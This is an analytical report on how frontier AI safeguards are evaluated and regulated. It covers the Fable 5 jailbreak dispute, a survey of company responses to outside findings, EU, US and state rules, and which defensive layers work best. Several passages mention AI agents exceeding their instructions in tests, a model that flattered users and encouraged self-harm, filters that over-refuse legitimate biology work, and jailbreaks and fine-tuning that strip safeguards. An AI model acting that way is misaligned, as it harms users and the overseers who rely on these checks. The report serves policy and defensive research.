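Anthropic drafted this scale after a public dispute over a finding about its own product, and under the scale that finding looks trivial. The criteria are sensible, and security teams in other industries also rank flaws by how much harm they allow and how easily people can exploit them. But a developer that rates findings about itself has an interest in low ratings, and the rule against lowering a calculated score does not correct a first score that was too low.

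The project's partners reduce this problem only slightly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on the common scoring system and on a shared playbook for responding. They bring outside expertise, and Amazon's researchers had already found a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. But all three also sell Fable 5 through their cloud services, so none of them would gain from a rating that took it off the market.

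Self-assessment is common elsewhere in the field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that developers had carried out 68% of them. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones worked with several developers, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

Tech Policy Press argues that other high-stakes industries do not rely on companies to judge their own risks, citing drug trials as an example. Drug companies do run trials of their own products, but under a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration established. The comparison is still useful, because an equivalent for jailbreaks would let the developer do much of the testing while someone else set the method and checked the result.

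A practical reason to keep the developer involved is that only Anthropic has the records that would show how often Amazon's technique worked and whether monitoring detected it. An outside assessor without those records might rate a harmless bypass as critical or miss a serious one. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could publish its score on each criterion with the evidence, and an outsider with access to the records could score the same finding separately. Readers could then see whether the two disagreed about the facts or about how to weigh them.

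It also matters who the outsider is. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes between in-house, contracted and independent evaluation. It argues that policy discussions pay too little attention to independent evaluators, who can respond quickly to new problems. Amazon is hard to place in this scheme because it is not a contractor for Anthropic but, as an investor and distributor, is hardly independent either. Its finding still turned out to be real, so findings from reporters with such ties should be checked rather than ignored.

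### What companies did about 179 serious findings

The Fable 5 case received worldwide attention, which makes it a poor guide to what usually happens. Stephen Casper and three co-authors conducted a much broader survey for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded.

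| Group | Number | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | A distinct finding about frontier models in one of the reports |
| Adverse findings | 211 | An empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | Meets risk criteria that the researchers set in advance |
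| Findings without a documented response | 154 | The company has not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response |

The 154 findings make up 86% of the 179 significant-risk findings but only about 14% of all findings, most of which were not adverse. It would therefore be wrong to say that companies ignored 86% of what evaluators told them.

The rule for adverse findings uses the companies' own safety frameworks as its standard. A company can't easily dismiss a finding as an outsider's personal concern if its own policy treats that kind of hazard as serious. But the rule may leave out harms that the frameworks don't cover.

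A company's response counts only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It must also have publicly documented the measure and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Finally, the researchers must judge the measure proportionate to the risk. A general promise to improve safety would not count, and neither would a good fix that the company never linked to the evaluator's work.

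For example, Anthropic responded to Amazon's report by adding a classifier, describing it in a public post and naming the report as the reason. The response was therefore specific, documented and attributed. Anthropic would have failed that test if it had only made its first argument, that weaker models could do the same, even if the argument was correct.

The Belfer Center study also found some documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action. For all the other findings, any pressure to respond had to come from the company itself, its customers or public criticism.

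### Why a response may be invisible

Companies' responses met the test for 25 of the 179 serious findings, so they acted proportionately on at least 14%. The study cannot set an upper limit on this share, because a company may act without telling anyone. If companies had quietly made adequate repairs for half of the other 154 findings, the true share would be 57%.

A developer may have ordinary reasons for saying nothing about a repair. Describing it may help attackers find a way around it. Developers also retrain their models constantly, and one round of safety training may fix a dozen reported weaknesses without anyone tracking which report led to which fix. A company may prefer not to credit an outsider for commercial or legal reasons. It may also not have had time to report a repair, since the latest findings in the study date from August 2026 and retraining a model and writing up the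 result can take months.

OpenAI made repairs after METR and Redwood Research reviewed its internal monitoring. Even if those repairs worked, under the Belfer rules the findings would still count as unanswered unless OpenAI itself had publicly described the repairs and credited the evaluators.

A company may also have a good reason to do nothing. It might judge that another layer already stops the attack, or that the tested model will soon leave the market. Evaluators can be wrong too. The researchers' criteria are meant to exclude minor findings, but a company with better records might still disagree with them about what was proportionate.

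Other features of the method probably make the companies look better than they are. A repair can meet the test even if the evaluator could not confirm that it worked, as happened with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The study also counts only published evaluations, so it misses findings that evaluators had to keep confidential.

The 86% is therefore best understood as a measure of how rarely the public can check what companies do. This is a serious problem in its own right, since outsiders cannot tell a company that fixes weaknesses quietly from one that ignores them. Even when publishing the details would help attackers, a company could say which finding it had fixed and who had confirmed the fix.

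The study compares AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up. This conclusion is close to Casper's position in earlier work, where he argued for giving evaluators deeper access. Readers can accept the study's counts without accepting its recommendation, but similar views may have influenced what it counted as proportionate.

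### One sudden response and many missing ones

The government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's call, over a bypass that looks minor on the evidence now public. Companies have documented no adequate response to 154 findings that passed a test for significant risk. The two cases are not exactly comparable, since one involves a government and the other mostly companies, but the strength of the response does not seem to follow from the seriousness of the finding in either case.

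Amazon's finding stood out because the company telephoned senior officials directly, and they already consulted it. Third Way, a US think tank, objects that the officials who acted had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, and that nobody had systematically determined that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. It adds that GPT-5.5 has similar capabilities but was treated very differently. That comparison is fair when Fable 5's safeguards are working, but less fair if officials were worried about the Mythos 5 abilities behind those safeguards, which Anthropic says exceed those of any other model in cybersecurity.

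An agreed severity scale might have given Anthropic and the government a common set of questions on 12 June, and might make it harder for a developer to leave a high-rated finding unanswered. But Anthropic and the officials disagreed about the facts, and a scale can't resolve that unless both sides trust whoever establishes the facts.

A recent audit shows that a more orderly exchange is possible. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO investigators set off safeguards on all four, including account suspensions, but still got usable attack information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO completed its report on 16 October and released it a month later.

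All four companies replied in writing, which gave them a chance to correct errors while GAO kept control of the report's content. Anthropic pointed out that the tests were too few for statistical significance and could not support a comparison between platforms, and GAO agreed. OpenAI asked which details in the attack plans had come from ChatGPT. GAO referred it to the report's methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information an attacker could use.

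GAO withheld its methods and did not name the platforms in its detailed findings. That was prudent, but as a result the public cannot match a later repair to a particular weakness. The companies described their general work on safeguards, which would probably not satisfy the Belfer Center's test.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to both the company and the body that oversees its evaluators, so that the body can hold the company to any corrective action. Businesses that use the model would learn only what concerned their own systems, and the evaluations would also be used in anonymous summaries of recurring failures. A company could then keep a repair secret from attackers but would still have to prove that it had made one. This would not necessarily have prevented the Fable 5 suspension,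 because Amazon was not acting as an evaluator under such a body and could still have called the White House first.

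## What do laws and agreements require?

Laws on advanced AI seldom prescribe particular safeguards. Most require the developer to manage the risk and document how it does so. They differ on whether outsiders must test the safeguards, what the developer must show them, and what happens after a bad result.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. This is roughly the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models lead to large-scale harm to health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European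 Commission that supervises these models. The text does not specify who does the testing, so testing by a developer's own staff could meet the requirement.

A voluntary code provides for outside evaluators. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The European Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed it. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Signing is not a complete defence either, because the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

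### Which safeguards the Code requires

Developers who sign the Code must have safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks. The Code lists most of the familiar layers, but only as examples: cleaning training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. A developer could comply with a single very good safeguard, and the Code doesn't explicitly require developers who use several to make sure that the safeguards fail independently.

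Two other provisions partly make up for this. The developer must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. It must also test a safeguard more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on it, so a classifier that does nearly all the blocking needs the most thorough testing. Neither provision requires the developer to measure how often two layers miss the same request.

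The safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems built from them. Samwald and colleagues want developers to consider the surrounding software where they can reasonably foresee it, and to monitor the model inside their own products. But a developer could still read its duty to get outside evaluation as covering the model and its filters, but not account-level monitoring or the complete product.

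### Outside evaluators and the unprotected model

Before a model goes on the market, developers must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the developers' own evaluations. The external evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, good information security and an agreement to protect confidential material.

The Code requires the developer to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's activations, its chain of thought and the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". It also lists the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

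The Code's list covers much of the contextual information that evaluators need, but it does not include misuse records, filter thresholds, or the share of traffic the developer monitors. An evaluator could receive everything on the list and still be unable to judge whether a persistent attacker would lose their account. Because the list is not exhaustive, evaluators and developers can disagree about whether adequate information includes misuse records.

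After release, developers must still give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on sale, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Each developer publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

Developers also may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use a finding as a threat. A developer can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, but it may do so for longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. These terms are better than those of OpenAI's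 embedded assessments in one respect, because they limit how long a company can withhold an unwelcome result from the public.

### Two exceptions

The first exception applies to "a similarly safe or safer model". Suppose a developer has put its largest model through the full assessment and then wants to release a smaller, cheaper one. It can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

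1. It foresees no materially different way in which the smaller model could cause harm.
2. The smaller model scores no higher than the larger one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. It knows of no difference, including in the safeguards, that could reasonably raise the risk by a material amount.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the founder of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and cites Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. The clause saves a small number of evaluators from repeating work, and a weaker model is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that a stronger one lacks.

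The case for skipping a test of the safeguards is weaker. A benchmark score can show that the smaller model has no more virology knowledge, but it can't show that the model's filters are connected correctly. The third condition covers only differences that the smaller model's developer knows about, so a hidden configuration fault, like those the UK AI Security Institute found in OpenAI's products, would not stop the developer from claiming the exception.

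The same exception removes the duty to give evaluators access after release. A model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as the safe comparison without having gone through the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The second exception applies when a developer fails to appoint qualified evaluators "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty and justify the exception to the AI Office. A search could easily fail in a field of a few dozen organisations. A developer might also make its search fail by offering terms that good evaluators refuse, though this would be hard to defend because the Code separately requires adequate access.

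### What follows from a bad result in Europe

If a developer does not find the risks acceptable, it must take measures before going further, for example by improving the safeguards, restricting access, or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. The developer applies this rule using criteria it wrote itself, though the Code requires measurable risk tiers and a safety margin that allows for somebody getting past the safeguards. A bad report from an outside evaluator does not block a release, but the developer must explain to the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision, and include any available reports from them.

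The developer puts the explanation in a Model Report, which resembles a safety case. In it, the developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report and repeat the parts of the assessment that no longer hold. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish this work before the changed version goes on sale. This requirement is a sensible way to deal with a developer that weakens a classifier after a good test, provided the developer admits the change is material. For changes the developer did not make, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time".

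The AI Office normally receives the unredacted Model Report by the time of release, but the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The regulator may therefore see some repairs that companies never announce.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules, including by demanding information, access or recalls, although developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). It can appoint independent experts for the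 work and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

These experts differ from the Code's evaluators because the developer does not choose them. If their evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may request further safeguards. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. The Commission can decide whether to use these powers, so a developer cannot assume that an official test will or will not happen.

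### The American executive order

US federal policy relies on cooperation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

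A participating developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not require the developer to have any safeguards, and the tests it describes measure hacking ability, so weak safeguards need not affect the result. The order also states that this part does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval before release. The 30-day limit is a maximum, while Europe's 20 business days, which is about as long, is a suggested minimum.

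Despite the voluntary approach, the government used compulsory powers it had under other laws. Ten days after the president signed the order, officials used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It adds that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. The assessments would add technical scrutiny, but the centres work under contracts with the Department of Defense, so they would be more independent of the companies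 than of the government.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to the accord, and the accord may have helped some evaluators gain access to companies, but it gives outsiders no legal right to access if a company refuses.

### Illinois, New York and California

Illinois adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It was the third state to pass such a law for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

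According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework, and update it every year. The framework must address catastrophic risk assessments, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company.

The act also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. The auditor's task is to check compliance. If a developer's framework promises a yearly review of its classifiers, for example, an auditor can confirm that the review took place even if the classifiers are easy to bypass. A red team would find that weakness but might not learn whether the developer had done the review. An audit could include an attack on the safeguards, and would be more useful if it did.

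Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to need an audit, so publicity may deter these developers more than the fine. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no one knows yet how deep the audits will go.

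A federal rule could eventually replace parts of the Illinois one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must list federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, including on independent audits. Executive Order 14409 would almost certainly not qualify on audits, since it does not require any.

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 use the same basic template as the Illinois act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must publish a framework, report on their models and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but neither law requires them to hire an auditor. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note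 that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

### What the companies promise

These laws turn a company's own safety framework into a standard that others can hold it to, so the framework's wording matters. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. On risk treatment, which includes safeguards against misuse and model theft, the median was 21%.

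A score of 21% measures how much the company has committed to in writing. It does not mean that the company has few safeguards or that they seldom work, because a developer can run excellent classifiers without having promised to keep them.

The researchers looked for commitments that if a model becomes dangerous to a stated degree, its safeguards must meet a stated standard. For example, a developer might promise that once its model helps novices complete half of a set of virology tasks, the safeguards must withstand 40 hours of attack by experts. An outsider could test a commitment like this. Most frameworks instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance, particularly safeguards against loss of control over a model.

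Outside checks are among the weaker parts of the frameworks. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight companies and found that three had no public framework and that two frameworks mentioned neither internal nor external audit.

The scores have limits. SaferAI staff based the criteria on an earlier proposal by some of the same people, and the scoring required judgement. The frameworks also date from 2025, and companies revise them. But the researchers also compared the companies with existing practice. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much firmer promises were feasible at the time.

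Some vagueness may be justified, because a promise to use one particular filter could stop a developer from replacing it with a better one. This justifies vagueness about methods more than vagueness about results, since a developer can commit to withstanding 40 hours of attack and still choose which safeguards to use.

California's approach may encourage vagueness, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to remove any promise it could break. The EU's Code partly avoids this problem by specifying what a framework has to contain.

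### Where the rules leave gaps

| Instrument | Must there be safeguards? | Must outsiders test them? | What must the outsiders see? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, appropriate to the risk and robust under attack | Yes for those who sign, with two exceptions | As appropriate, the least protected version, chain of thought, training data and past results | The developer must act if it finds the risk unacceptable; the Commission can request measures or a recall |
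| Executive Order 14409 | No | No; developers may let the government test hacking ability | The model, for up to 30 days, if the developer takes part | The model may count as "covered", but the order creates no power to block it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers must publish and follow a framework that addresses them | Yearly compliance audit of large developers | The act sets rules on access | Publication rules; fines for violating the act |
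| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers must publish a framework | No duty to hire an auditor | No auditor to inform | In California, fines for violating the framework |
| Company frameworks of 2025 | Mostly in general terms | Few firm promises | The company decides | Usually at the company's discretion |

The same finding can have very different consequences under these rules. Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biological requests a month after a model's release, and nobody has used it to cause harm. Under the EU's Code, the developer has to consider whether the jailbreak undermines its case for selling the model. If it does, the developer must reassess the risk, and the AI Office will see the new report. In Illinois, the developer must notify the authorities within 72 hours if the discovery counts as a critical safety incident. Otherwise, the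 jailbreak might not come up until the next audit, which could be most of a year away. In California and New York, much depends on what the developer promised in its framework to do about jailbreaks. The executive order does not apply, because it concerns hacking ability before release.

None of these rules specifically requires the person who found a jailbreak to check the fix. A developer could therefore follow the Code and still be in the position OpenAI was in with GPT-5.5, when the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the model's final safeguards. A regulator could close this gap fairly easily by asking for the version on sale to be retested with variations on the original attack.

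A larger gap concerns models that only the developer uses. The Code requires lighter tests throughout development, but the full assessment, with outside evaluators, can wait until just before a model goes on the market. An agent could work inside the company for months before then. The Illinois framework must at least address that risk, and an auditor could check whether the company follows it. But none of these rules clearly requires an outsider to test whether the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent.

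## Which layers are most useful?

A layer of safeguards is useful if it removes risk that the other layers leave behind, and if legitimate users can accept its drawbacks, such as refused requests, delays and lost privacy.

Which layer is most useful depends on the danger. Screening DNA orders may prevent someone from making a virus, but it won't stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer. Developers and researchers disagree about which layers deserve the most effort, probably in part because they are thinking of different dangers.

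### Making the model itself safer

OpenAI regards a model's own alignment as the main protection against its harmful actions. Safeguards trained into a model work wherever it runs, including inside the developer's company and in customers' software. Unlike most other layers, they can reduce both misuse and the model's own harmful actions. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's shortcut test, in which GPT-6 Astra never took the forbidden shortcut. However, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

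The main weakness is that developers cannot fully specify or check the behaviour they want. They mostly train models on human ratings, and Bengio and colleagues call positive ratings a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour. Models sometimes learn to flatter people, and some answers are hard to rate. Even an experienced doctor would need time to judge a model's advice on giving a blood thinner to a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of falls. Refusal training also lags behind new jailbreaks.

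### Classifiers that developers can update quickly

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, which it can change without retraining the model they protect. For example, Claude Fable 5 returned with a new cyber classifier 19 days after its suspension.

FAR.AI also favours more screening. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers monitor a model's reasoning and internal signals, and use input and output filters that are independent of each other. It also recommends strengthening the instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions a model follows when they conflict, and testing combinations of jailbreak techniques. Some developers already use publicly described versions of these defences, so others could adopt them fairly easily. But FAR.AI compared models with whatever safeguards each one had, so its results do not show how much each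 recommended layer would add.

Classifiers can seriously hinder legitimate users, especially in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on biological tasks and found that most refusals came from the provider's filters. The filters seemed to react to warning signs in the wording of a request instead of analysing the biological risk. Recognising a real threat in these tasks could require analysing DNA sequences or protein structures. When the filters let a task through, the agent sometimes identified a deeper hazard through its own reasoning. An oversensitive filter can therefore block harmless research and stop requests from reaching a layer that can better assess their risk.

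Making the filters more permissive also carries a risk. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests for biological refusals, warns that a permissive strategy may leave the information most relevant to misuse too lightly restricted. It also recognizes a drawback of broad refusal, which withholds useful scientific knowledge.

### Detecting and stopping misusers

Account-level monitoring barely inconveniences most users, because the developer restricts an account only when something looks suspicious. It can also connect requests that seem harmless on their own. Anthropic pointed to this layer when it defended Fable 5 in June 2026.

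The best evidence for monitoring and bans is indirect. The UK AI Security Institute's attacks on OpenAI's products in 2025 set off many warnings, but the exercise did not test whether bans would have kept the attackers out.

Bengio and colleagues add that some kinds of misuse are hard to detect, and that enforcement can inadvertently hinder useful safety research. A researcher who probes a model for weaknesses can look much like an attacker. Monitoring also reduces innocent users' privacy.

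### Restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI both use tiered access. But because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, anyone who gets past the public product's safeguards can reach the restricted abilities.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose removing those abilities from the public version. They consider separate models for different users the gold standard but think training and running several would be too expensive. They instead add modules to a single model during pretraining, the first stage of training, and direct what the model learns about a subject such as virology into one of them. The developer can then switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for approved laboratories. In experiments with data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, switching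 off a module disabled the targeted ability and preserved the others.

This would make a jailbreak much less useful, because the public version would have less to unlock. It would also reduce the need for filters that block every question mentioning a virus. The method is still experimental, though, and separating offensive from defensive cybersecurity may be harder than separating virology from history.

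Vetting strict enough to keep out impostors also excludes legitimate researchers who lack the right credentials. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. A vetted scientist who turns to crime may therefore face fewer obstacles than a member of the public.

### Strengthening defences outside the developer

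Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point, because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Screening at this step works whichever AI model, if any, the customer used, so a jailbreak that defeats a chatbot's filters has no direct effect on it.

*Building Barricades* (2026), a study of AI agents that plan the biological production of chemicals, recommends extending this screening to the enzymes that matter most in making toxins. Suppliers already screen for other biological threats, and an industry-led group has begun to deploy checks for these enzymes. Suppliers could also look for suspicious combinations of purchases, such as chemicals ordered with particular equipment, although this would require collecting more information about innocent customers.

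The main weakness of DNA screening is that it has often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI tools can design sequences that look different but do the same thing. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark on which every AI agent tested outperformed the median human expert at tasks that included evading screening. Access to a capable model could therefore weaken this outside layer too, so it is less independent of the developer's safeguards than it appears.

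There is also hardly any concrete evidence on how effective most such measures are against risks from AI, according to Bengio and colleagues. The case for DNA screening rests mainly on where it sits in the process, which is a good reason to improve it but does not show how many attacks it would stop.

### How the answer changes in three cases

**A novice seeking biological help** has to get useful answers and then carry out the work. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. But in a 2026 study of computer-based biological tasks, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. These results suggest that AI helps novices more with planning than with laboratory work. That may have changed with newer models, and according to another analysis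 that Chan and colleagues cite, the practical barriers are overstated.

Classifiers are probably the most useful layer here, because few novices can develop a new jailbreak. They become less useful once a working jailbreak is public, since a novice can copy it. DNA screening is then the most valuable addition, because it acts at a different step and uses different information.

**A skilled attacker using many accounts** can start again after each ban, so better classifiers make success harder but may not prevent it. Removing the dangerous ability from the public version is probably the best protection, if it doesn't make the model much less useful to everyone else. Until then, strong identity checks make banned accounts harder to replace. The attacker may also steal a vetted user's account or switch to a model with public weights.

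**An agent that exceeds its instructions** may be working for an honest customer, so identity checks and input checks do little to stop it. A sandbox is probably the most useful layer because it can limit the damage whatever the model's reasons, but it must be set up correctly, as the incidents in tests of Anthropic's models showed.

Some agents need the internet to do their work, so a sandbox cannot be the only protection. Developers also have to check actions before they take effect and ask a person to approve the riskiest ones. Monitoring the chain of thought can help, but it helps less with models that are harder to monitor, such as Astra.

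Safeguards against misuse can sometimes help in this case too. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, probably because the agents' actions resembled hacking. Such a classifier would be much less likely to stop an agent from deleting the wrong customer records.

| Layer | Novice seeking biological help | Skilled attacker with many accounts | Agent that exceeds its instructions | Main cost to legitimate users |
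|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer training | Refuses most obvious requests | Persistent attacks may succeed | Makes such actions less common | Needless refusals |
| Classifiers | Probably most useful | Make each success more expensive | Useful if they check actions | Blocked work, especially in biology |
| Account-level monitoring | May stop repeated attempts | Weak if new accounts are easy to open | Little use | Loss of privacy; mistaken bans |
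| Vetted access | Keeps the strongest help from most novices | Probably most useful if the public version lacks the ability | Little use | Excludes people without credentials |
| DNA screening | Strong second barrier | Useful, but may miss unfamiliar sequences | Little use in most cases | Delays; loss of privacy |
| Sandbox and human approval | Little use | Limits what the attacker can do through the model's tools | Sandbox probably most useful | Slower work; some tasks impossible |

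### Why models with public weights lose most of the layers

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer controls the input checks, output checks, accounts or sandbox. It can publish filters with the model, but users can trivially disable them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026). The paper also reports that people have further trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

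A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because people have their own copies. Hosting platforms can remove a dangerous model from their sites, which stops many casual users but not someone who has already saved it.

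Public weights also have large benefits. Researchers can study the model in detail, hospitals can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and communities can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. If a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, these benefits may easily justify the loss of control.

That judgement can change quickly as open-weight models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the capability. Restricting a new capability to vetted users may therefore delay wider access by only a few months. The Consensus made society's resilience a separate research priority partly because preventing the misuse of open-weight models is so difficult. Resilience measures such as DNA screening and offline backups still work when the developer has no control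 over the model.

### What filtering the training data can preserve

Removing dangerous material before training is one of the few developer safeguards that remain in an open-weight model after its release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full dataset and others on versions without documents on dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses).

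The researchers first searched the documents for a list of suspicious terms. They kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up about 92% of the main training data. The stronger version of the filter removed all the others. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed suspicious documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

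The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Someone could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone to measure the lost knowledge properly.

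The protection also lasted longer than that of earlier methods. The researchers trained the models on dangerous subjects for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this training at least ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary training on unrelated text quickly undid one of those added safeguards, circuit breaking, but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

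Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, did help in that case, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with virology but very little specific information to be rude. Results vary even for knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

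Later work suggests that undoing the protection takes few resources. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. They improved 99% as much for other proteins, so filtering preserved nearly all of the intended benefit of making the models larger.

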